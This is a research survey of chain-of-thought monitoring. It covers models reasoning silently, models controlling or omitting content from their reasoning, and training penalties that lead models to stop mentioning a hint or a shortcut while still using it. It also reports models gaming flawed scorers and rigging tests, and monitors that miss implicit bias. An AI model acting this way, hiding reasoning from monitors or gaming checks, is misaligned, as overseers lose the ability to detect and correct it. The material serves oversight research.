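It also depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that has changed quickly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

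AISI's first estimate for Astra, in September, was 30 minutes. It warned then that the figure might be too high if the model had met some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* offers a check on a wider range of tasks. Its researchers fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time *t* that a person would need:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^0.554)

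Here *h* is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In the main fit it was 18.7 minutes. Because the exponent is small, success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Astra has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of a minute and a half and about a 34% chance on a task of an hour. So an overseer can't assume that everything shorter than the horizon will be missing from the text, or that everything longer will appear in it.

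The 18.7-minute estimate rests on the bold assumption that Astra would fail ten hypothetical sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these sets because the curve fitted to the short-answer results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which they thought implausible. That figure was so high because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 real sets, and few of the tasks were long enough for it to fail. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes on the same suite, but with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

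The raw scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the imaginary tasks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
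| Predicting the result of a software test | 54% | 98% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The improvement is uneven. Astra can follow ten look-ups in a row without writing any of them down, but it still fails most of the sudoku puzzles. To learn whether a particular kind of misconduct would leave written traces, an overseer would have to test tasks of that kind, because the average is a poor guide.

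The new ability to reason silently matters more for longer schemes than for a simple trick like special-casing two dates, which earlier models could probably manage without writing it down. Earlier models would have had to write out their reasoning to form a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out, but newer models may not need to. An agent on a long task also gets many chances to reason silently, though it can't easily build on earlier reasoning that left nothing in the text.

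### What raises reasoning without text

In a November 2026 study of how this ability develops during training, OpenAI found that it improves as the base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of the first stage of training, so models get better at reasoning silently through ordinary progress, even if nobody penalises their chains of thought or wants them to be terse.

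OpenAI found that some architectural changes have the same effect. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once. A design with *recurrent depth* sends intermediate results through some of the layers again, so the model can take more dependent steps before writing anything. If a model with 100 layers ran 50 of them three times instead of once, it could take up to 200 dependent steps before producing the next token, and the extra steps would not be recorded in any text.

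Just before Astra's release, several outlets reported that OpenAI was already using something of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, pointed to a report in The Information about a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited what people could see to make the model more capable, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". *Astra is hard to monitor* says the model uses recurrent depth, but only a little, and that OpenAI believes this has barely affected monitoring.

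OpenAI attributes the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that this explains much of the decline, but points out that the drop is well outside the earlier trend and that nobody seems to have predicted it. OpenAI's November study confirms that architecture can move reasoning out of the text, as the reports said, but how much it did so in Astra is still disputed. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether architectures that do most of their reasoning internally will become dominant. If they do, the argument that long reasoning must pass through text will no longer hold.

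### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought could produce a clean transcript without a filter. In March 2026 OpenAI found little sign of this ability. Its researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing tests of science, programming and other subjects, and added an instruction about the reasoning to each, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. They then counted how often 13 models followed these instructions in their chains of thought.

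The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models interpreted the instructions correctly, and their chains of thought often included remarks that they were failing to follow them, but the failures continued. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its score only slightly. OpenAI called the result good news, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

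It soon rose. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from Astra's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Because the comparison uses texts of similar length, Astra's tendency to write less can't explain the difference.

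The effect of reinforcement learning has also become less clear. In the March study, OpenAI's researchers found that one open model's control over its chain of thought fell by more than a factor of ten during this training, which suggested that more training would keep chains of thought honest. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control. The March result came from a model with seven billion parameters trained only on mathematics, so it was probably a poor guide to the varied training that leading models receive.

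AISI's December tests also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, the recent models still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models to omit the content, and published no figures on how often models do so unprompted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers evidence closer to ordinary use. It reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. So the scratchpad argument still holds for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, but there are fewer of these than a year ago.

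### What a missing admission is worth

The hint experiments make it possible to put rough numbers on the sceptics' claim. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't use a planted hint, and then reads a raw trace that doesn't mention one. Call the rate at which the model mentions hints it has used *r*, and assume that it never claims to have used a hint when it hasn't. Then:

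probability that it used the hint, given no mention = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

If a developer removes every mention before the auditor sees the trace, all traces look alike, so the auditor learns nothing from them and stays at 50%.

| How often the model mentions a hint it used | Probability that it used one, if the raw trace has no mention | The same, if a filter removed all mentions | Admissions lost to the filter per 1,000 uses |
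|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 950 |
| 39% (R1, average) | 38% | 50% | 390 |
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average) | 43% | 50% | 250 |
| 2% (after training on wrong hints) | 49% | 50% | 20 |

The sceptics are right that a clean-looking trace is very weak evidence when a developer offers it as proof of good behaviour, even if nobody has filtered it. With Claude's admission rate of 25%, a raw trace without an admission lowers the auditor's suspicion only from 50% to 43%. At a rate of 2%, it has almost no effect.

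Deleting the bad steps can still do harm, because an admission is strong evidence when it does appear. A filter applied to Claude's traces would delete 250 admissions for every 1,000 times the model used a hint, and an auditor needs only a few to learn whether the model ever takes such shortcuts. The loss is small only when the model hardly ever admits anything, and then the auditor needs another source of evidence anyway. One possible source is a change in the model's answer. In the hint experiments, Chen and colleagues could tell that a hint had influenced Claude without reading its reasoning, because its answer changed from D to C when they added the hint.

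## What abandoned branches and hesitation reveal about errors

Chen and colleagues could compare Claude's two answers because they asked the question twice. A system that samples many attempts at every question allows this comparison every time, but it usually returns one attempt and discards the rest.

### Two clean solutions with different histories

Suppose an engineer asks a model how much load each of two footbridge beams can carry. For each beam, the system samples 64 independent solutions, a checker selects one, and the engineer receives a ten-line derivation. For the main beam, 60 of the 64 solutions give the figure the engineer received. For the side beam, only 9 do, and the other 55 give various other figures. The two derivations look equally clean, so the engineer has no reason to trust one more than the other.

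| | Main beam | Side beam |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that gave the delivered figure | 60 of 64 | 9 of 64 |
| Agreement share, *p* | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Standard error | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The standard error shows how far each share might be off because the system took only 64 samples:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / 64)

The gap between the two shares is about 15 times its standard error, so sampling chance can't explain it. If the engineer asked again without the checker, the model would repeat its figure about 94% of the time for the main beam and 14% of the time for the side beam.

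Agreement is also some evidence that an answer is right. A beam has one correct load, but a model can go wrong in many ways, so independent mistakes should produce different answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. The side beam's figure may still be right if the checker recognised the one sound method among many bad ones. In that case, though, the model got the answer wrong in 55 of 64 attempts, and the engineer is relying almost entirely on the checker.

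A model that has learned a wrong formula may use it in nearly every attempt, so an agreement share of 0.94 does not mean that the answer has a 94% chance of being correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science course had sampled from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 at a time. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the most common answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its majority answer was wrong. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four options, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that even where two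 small models' attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so Ding's figures may not carry over to the systems that overseers now worry about. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the models' attempts were right, by a factor of 2.7. So disagreement is a useful warning about a reasoning model, but agreement can't rule out an error that most of its attempts share. Before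 relying on agreement, an auditor would need to measure, on questions with known answers, how often that model is wrong when 90% of its attempts agree.

A developer can save the count as a single number if the system lets every attempt finish. Beam search and tree search drop most branches before they reach an answer, so there may be nothing to count. The surviving branches also share their early steps, so if 60 of 64 descend from the same wrong assumption, their agreement adds little to the evidence from one of them.

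Even a single attempt contains some of this evidence. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) stopped reasoning traces at intermediate points, had the model finish from each one, and collected the answers. The answers varied differently in correct and incorrect solutions. Using the most common answer instead of the final one raised accuracy by up to 13% on the 2024 AIME competition. No one could expect the same result from a cleaned transcript, because cleaning removes the points where the model was heading for a different answer.

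### Failed branches as a sign of error

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of a chain of thought consists of abandoned work. They had ten reasoning models answer 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 16 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned each chain of thought into a diagram of connected steps and marked the ones that belonged to failed attempts. From this the researchers calculated:

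failed-step share = steps marked as failed / all steps

In the day-counting example, two of the six steps were abandoned, the wrong diagnosis and the idea of special-casing two dates, so the share of abandoned steps would be 0.33 before the transcript is cleaned and zero afterward.

A "failed" step here is one the model abandoned, whether or not the step was wrong. An attempt with an undetected mistake can therefore have a failed-step share of zero and still end in a wrong answer. Hard questions produce both more abandoned steps and more wrong answers, so Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average, which amounts to comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts with a lower failed-step share were more often correct in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter chains of thought and less rechecking also tended to go with correct answers, but less consistently.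 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, did better on mathematics when it rechecked more.

The researchers then sampled 64 attempts at each 2025 AIME problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step share, which beat a random pick by roughly 5–13%. The labelling model had no access to the correct answers. Feng and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that failed steps cause errors, but this method could also work if failed steps only predicted errors without causing them. The competition also has only 30 problems.

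Their editing experiment is better evidence about causes. They took 240 traces that ended in a wrong answer, cut each off just after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared these continuations with ones produced after deleting the branch or replacing it with a short summary.

| Model | Which failed branch | Correct with the branch left in | Correct with a summary | Correct with the branch deleted |
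|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Apparently a model that has backtracked can still be misled by the attempt it gave up, which remains in the text it reads before writing the next token. But every trace in the experiment had gone wrong, so returning the model to an earlier point would probably have helped somewhat whatever was deleted, and this may explain part of the gain. None of the six conditions separated the two effects by deleting a sound stretch of the same length. The experiment also does not show what deleting dead ends does to attempts that were going to succeed.

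Even so, a high share of failed steps is a reason for an auditor to distrust a solution, while the model would do better without those steps in its context. A developer can serve both purposes by deleting the failed branch from the text the model continues from and keeping it in the log. The summaries are a partial alternative, since they preserved most of the gain in three of the four cases and still let the model see what it had tried.

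Models sometimes abandon good work, too. *ARBOR* (2026) traces the branches that models abandon as they solve puzzles. In the 24 Game, where a player combines numbers to make 24, 6.9% of the abandoned branches contained the solution that the model eventually gave. On logic-grid puzzles, models sometimes rebuilt a step that they had wrongly rejected, and in about a third of those cases the rebuilt step led to their final answer. Someone who read only the finished solution couldn't tell that the model had already found the right route and rejected it. An auditor who often sees this would look for the fault in how the model judges its own work, not in how it generates ideas.

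### Doubt and stated confidence

A model can state how confident it is in an answer, in words or as a percentage. Its confidence is well *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons, including some where they got fewer answers right. Their calibration improved steadily as their chains of thought went on.

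To find out why, the researchers made clean transcripts. They took chains of thought from a 32-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4.1 delete the backtracking and the alternatives, keeping only what directly supported the final answer. The original model then read the edited text and gave its answer and confidence again. In another version, GPT-4.1 removed only hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The researchers measured the damage by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence:

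calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and stated confidence)

Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives 20 answers at 65% confidence and gets 65% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08. The table shows results for 1,000 trivia questions. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

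| What the model read before answering | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original chain of thought | 72.7% | 0.042 | 78.2% |
| The same without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 83.7% |
| The same without backtracking and alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 73.4% |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 68.9% |

The clean transcript supported the answers as well as the original did, but it left the model's confidence about as badly calibrated as having no chain of thought. On a second, harder set of questions, calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.341 while accuracy hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that discarded steps carry information about errors that the surviving steps lack. An important limit for oversight is that the model itself was the reader, and a separate monitor might lose more or less from the cleaning.

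Without hedging phrases, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. These figures were too high overall but still separated right answers from wrong ones rather well. Forcing the model to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning did not reliably improve calibration, so the benefit seems to come from the alternatives it considers, not from the extra text itself.

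Althoubi also cites two less favourable studies. In a 2026 study, chains of thought raised models' confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. In a 2025 study, reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. An auditor shouldn't trust a model's stated confidence without checking it, even when the model has seen its full chain of thought.

### What the word "wait" is worth

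Some developers would like to remove hesitation to save money, since users pay for every token. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". A model scores every possible token before choosing the next one, and the researchers set the blocked words' scores so low that the model would almost never choose them. The table shows the effect on the 2025 AIME.

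| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words blocked | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so these accuracy changes amount to about one problem or less. The savings in length are much clearer. Blocking the words lowered accuracy more in other cases. On a visual reasoning test, one model's output became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME.

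The models kept checking their work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still caught a false root and verified its result, but without marking either step with "wait". An overseer who searched for such words would have missed some of the hesitation.

Research from 2026 is mixed on whether those words are a good sign of error. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied models that label what teachers and pupils say in class, found more tentative wording in the reasoning behind wrong labels. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that incorrect traces contain more repeated calculation and self-contradiction than correct ones, even when the two are equally long. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that "wait" and "but" remain among the most common sentence openings after a model has settled on its answer. They may not signal real doubt at that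 stage.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested hesitation words directly by inserting errors into partly written solutions. In one model, reinforcement learning raised the frequency of "wait" after error-free passages from 19.9% to 25.4%, but it also made the word better at distinguishing flawed passages from sound ones. The published sensitivity figures imply that the frequency of "wait" after an inserted error rose from about 47% to about 73%. If one passage in ten contains an error, a "wait" from the trained model raises the probability of an error from 10% to about 24%, which is enough to justify a closer look but far from proof.

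The same training weakened the link between writing "wait" and revising something, and another series of models showed no such shift towards more frequent alarms. So an auditor can't reuse one model's threshold for the next version. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) addresses part of the problem by building a separate list of hedging and checking words for each model and computing an uncertainty score from the balance between them.

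### Measuring what a monitor can learn

The evidence so far concerns ordinary errors. For misbehaviour, the broadest measurements come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues. OpenAI's summary of the work describes 13 tests of three types, across 24 environments. The last column of the table is an inference about what each type would lose if the monitor read a clean transcript.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor looks for | What cleaning might remove |
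|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the task, for example by adding a hint, so that the model behaves differently | Evidence that the change influenced the model | A mention of the hint in an abandoned attempt |
| Process | Set a problem that can be solved in only a few ways | The steps the model took | Little, if the successful route survives |
| Outcome-property | Set a task in which they can establish, say, whether the model cheated | Signs that the model cheated | The passage in which the model first considers cheating |

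The score has to reward a monitor for catching what it should and penalise it for false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

*Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of innocent cases that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 cheats and clears 80 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

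Hints need an extra calculation, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses option C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 80% with one. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 80 choices of C, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) writes out one version of the resulting score:

score = share of hinted answers that the monitor flags / smallest share that the hint must have caused

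The score cannot exceed 1. If the monitor attributes 60% of the choices of C to the hint, it scores 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80.

### Longer traces and their cost

Guan and colleagues found that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. Longer chains of thought usually contain more dead ends and second thoughts, so the finding fits the idea that these are informative. But the tests did not separate discarded steps from the rest, so longer reasoning might be easier to monitor because it explains the steps the model kept more fully.

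Longer reasoning is also not necessarily easier to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found no significant association between changes in length and changes in monitorability in looped models, which use recurrent depth. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that allowing longer responses during training reduced monitorability in most subject areas. The finding by Guan and colleagues instead concerns letting an already trained model reason for longer.

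A developer who wants more readable reasoning can run a smaller model for longer, a trade-off called the monitorability tax. To measure this tax, OpenAI trained models with amounts of initial computing power that differed by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at settings where average test scores were equal.

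The extra cost comes from the number of tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 1,000 tokens, while one with 20 billion needs 10,000 to do equally well. The large model uses about 200 trillion operations and the small one about 400 trillion, so the developer pays twice as much for computation with the small model. The user may also wait longer, since the small model must write ten times as many tokens in sequence. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

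Asking questions afterwards takes less compute, because the developer can do it only in suspicious cases. The researchers kept the original chain of thought and answer in front of the model, asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the model's new reasoning. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less, so the useful admissions were mostly in the new chain of thought. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They suggest another reason to keep discarded steps, since a model questioned about a transcript without them would have less of its earlier reasoning to draw on.

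### What the scores can miss

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that researchers generally can't identify which of the 80 choices of C the hint caused, because that would require knowing what the model would have done in the same run without the hint. A monitor could therefore flag the wrong 60 choices and still get full credit.

Sampling creates another problem because the tests keep only questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and some effects look clear by chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran the public tests on its own model, using 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without. If the model had a 50% chance of choosing C in both conditions, the two sets would still differ by 13 percentage points or more in about a third of comparisons. The tests therefore select questions with one set of responses and score the monitor with another.

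The choice of tasks may matter more than either problem. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compared prompts that tell a model to do something covert with prompts that contain only a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant fact about a job candidate. When the influence was explicit, a monitor reading the chain of thought detected 60–94% of the changes in behaviour, because models tended to repeat the instruction even when told to conceal it. Detection was lower when the influence was implicit, and fell as low as 5% after the researchers added instructions like those a developer might use to reduce irrelevant bias. The bias remained, but the model stopped writing about it. Tests with explicit instructions may therefore overestimate how often monitors detect bias that nobody planted.

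An average over many tests can also hide weak spots. OpenAI found most of its models fairly monitorable, but very hard to monitor on Scruples, which tests whether they tailor their judgements to please the user. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of the tests on 12 models and compared the results with how well each model could control its chain of thought. The relationship varied with the test and the kind of control. A single overall score may therefore give little indication of whether a monitor would catch a coding agent that rigs a test. The labels used to grade the monitor on such cheating may themselves be wrong. If a task that researchers designed to be impossible has a legitimate solution, a monitor that correctly sees no cheating will be marked wrong.

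### The missing test of pruning

No published study appears to measure directly how pruning during search affects the detection of misbehaviour. The closest evidence is about hiding the chain of thought entirely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which open models admitted in their chains of thought that a misleading hint had influenced them. A monitor that read only the visible answer would have missed 55.4% of these cases. By contrast, a pruned search still leaves the chain of thought of the attempt it delivers. It is unknown how many admissions would be found only in the rejected branches.

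An experiment using existing methods could settle this. Researchers would give a coding agent tasks with known ways to cheat, run a search, and save every branch with its score. One monitor would read only the delivered attempt, another would also read the rejected branches, and a third would get the delivered attempt with the agreement share and the number of rejections. They could then compare how many cheats each monitor caught at the same false-alarm rate.

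They would need to test how well each monitor judges whether the delivered attempt cheated and how well it estimates how often the model cheats in general. The rejected branches should help a great deal with the general estimate, but perhaps much less with judging the delivered attempt. If the agent special-cased two dates in a branch that the checker rejected, and then fixed the leap-year rule in the branch it delivered, a monitor that read both might wrongly flag the delivered fix as cheating.

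Researchers would also need to find out whether what the agent wrote affected what it did. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to interpret a model, and that researchers should resample from points along it to see what usually follows. Using this method, it found that models' statements about self-preservation had little effect on their final decisions. The same could be true of a rejected plan to special-case a test. If researchers delete the plan, let the agent continue 100 times, and it special-cases the test as often as before, then the plan did not cause the cheating, though it may still have been a reliable warning.

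## How much training pressure changes what a model writes

An overseer can find warning signs in discarded steps only while the model still writes them. Baker and colleagues showed that penalizing flagged reasoning throughout training can leave almost no sign of cheating in the text. Most real models are trained under milder pressure. Developers reward brevity, sound logic or polite answers, and when they grade chains of thought by accident, they may do so in only a few per cent of training attempts. How much evidence an overseer loses depends on what the developer rewards and how much of the training that reward affects.

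### Rewards that help and rewards that conflict

A developer who rewards a model for its results, such as programs that pass their tests, may add a second reward that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. In one framework, the result reward affects how the model does the task, because only some ways of working produce a passing program, and the text reward affects how the model words its chain of thought. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall when an honest description of the work would reduce the text reward.

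In this framework, a text reward is *in conflict* with the result reward if high-scoring text cannot describe the work that produces a high-scoring result. It is *orthogonal* if some text both scores well and describes that work accurately. It is *aligned* if the model has to do better work to write high-scoring text. The table applies these definitions to the agent that repaired the day-counting program.

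| What the developer rewards in the text | Relation to passing the tests | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in capital letters | Orthogonal, because the agent can state any plan in capitals | None |
| A correct account of the bug, when nobody can rig the tests | Aligned, because a correct diagnosis leads to a working fix | Improves |
| No mention of special-casing, when special-casing passes the tests | In conflict, because the agent cannot describe what it is doing | Falls |
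| Fewer words than the work needs | In conflict, because some of the steps no longer fit | Falls |

The framework was tested on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into a program, and a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, and a length penalty pushed the model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others.

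Models also found conflicting rewards much harder to satisfy. They start with a strong tendency to write down the important steps of a difficult task, and it takes strong training pressure to overcome it. This may explain why rewarding hiding produced none in some earlier experiments. The framework assumes that the model's text was transparent to begin with and that the important work happens there, so it is less useful for studying shortcuts that a model can take without writing anything.

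### Does step checking belong among the helpful rewards?

The framework links aligned rewards to process supervision. If a checker penalises flawed steps and rewards sound ones, the model has to work out the right steps before it can write them, and the right answer follows. This argument is convincing for a multiplication that the model can't do without writing out its steps.

In the experiments, monitorability stayed high under aligned rewards, whereas the framework predicts that it should improve. A model whose text is already transparent has little room to improve, so the tests may have been unable to show a benefit. The coin task is also unusually easy to grade, because the coin has one correct state after every flip. The step checkers that developers train are much less exact. In the *VeriGate* experiment, a model learned to write steps that satisfied its training checker but not an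 independent one. When a checker is that easy to fool, a model can score well without doing sound work, so the reward is no longer aligned.

The classification also depends on the task. Suppose a developer rewards the day-counting agent for logically valid steps. The reward is probably aligned if the agent cannot rig the tests. An agent that can rig them might write that special-casing two dates will make the test pass, which is a valid step. A checker that accepts this step does not affect monitorability, but a stricter checker that marks it down puts the text reward in conflict with the result reward. A developer therefore can't conclude that process supervision is safe in general, and has to ask for each training task whether the model could succeed in a way that the checker would penalise it for describing.

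A model's written reasoning can become less informative even when training doesn't reward the text itself. Anwar and colleagues trained one model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed scorer that accepted any negative number as correct. They trained a second model to translate mathematical statements into a formal language and rewarded it if the translation compiled, so a trivially true statement was enough. Both models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, sometimes with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The researchers had hinted at the negative-number trick in the prompt, so the mathematics result shows that reasoning and answers can diverge without pressure on the text, but not how often they would.

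Overseers could easily misread the resulting text. A judge model rated its legibility at nearly 4 out of 4 in every condition. The judge also rated coverage, or how fully the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. In a programming task, coverage rose from 0.81 to 1.67 when the researchers added a monitor's penalty, even though the monitor became worse at recognising hacks. A developer relying on these ratings would have concluded that the penalty had improved the reasoning.

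In that task, how much the chain of thought revealed about the program that followed was a better warning sign. Under the penalty, this measure fell along with the monitor's accuracy, and the two had an average correlation of 0.84 over training. A developer can compute the measure without knowing which programs are hacks. But in the translation task it was almost unrelated to the monitor's accuracy, so a steady value doesn't prove that the monitor still works.

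### Penalties on the answer that reach the reasoning

Developers who leave the chain of thought ungraded still grade answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines whether leaving the reasoning ungraded is enough to protect it from training pressure, and describes two ways in which penalizing answers can also change the reasoning.

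Training on a model's answers can generalise to its reasoning. The same network writes both, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too.

The other follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let *T* be the reward for the task and *P* the penalty for something in the answer. In simplified form, training changes the model after each attempt by:

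change = (T − P) × (push towards this chain of thought + push towards this answer, given the chain of thought)

The penalty depends only on the answer, but it also affects how strongly training reinforces the chain of thought. Suppose every attempt completes the task and earns 1, and loses 1 if the answer mentions a forbidden shortcut. If the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the answer does too in 80% of attempts. If the reasoning leaves it out, the answer mentions it in only 10%. Attempts then earn an average of 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training favours reasoning that leaves it out.

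The paper tests this on three tasks, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Task and model | What the penalty targeted in the answer | What happened to the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that only the checking script contains (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the script, or talking about reading it | The model mentioned reading the answer from the script less often, but nearly always submitted it |
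| Factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 (Qwen-14B) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished |
| Answer a question when only a hint gives the randomised answer (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | The model mentioned the hint much less often, but still used it |

In the tasks with the script and the hint, the model could not reliably succeed without the shortcut, so its success shows that it was still using the shortcut. For the polynomial task, however, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, drew the objection that a model that no longer writes the expanded derivative has simply stopped doing what the penalty forbade. The researchers agreed and now treat that task as evidence that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons, not as a case of hiding.

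The paper offers two remedies. One, called *mind and face*, gives the reasoning to one model and the answer to another, so a lesson about answers can't generalise through shared weights. The other, *reward targeting*, removes the penalty from the part of the update that concerns the reasoning:

change = T × push towards this chain of thought + (T − P) × push towards this answer, given the chain of thought

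With both remedies, the spillover disappeared in the script task and the model still earned a high reward. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives returned with no loss of reward. In the hint task, the model again mentioned the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but its training reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also preserved the mentions, with a smaller loss of reward. A developer would probably not accept even that smaller loss in a commercial model without knowing what caused it.

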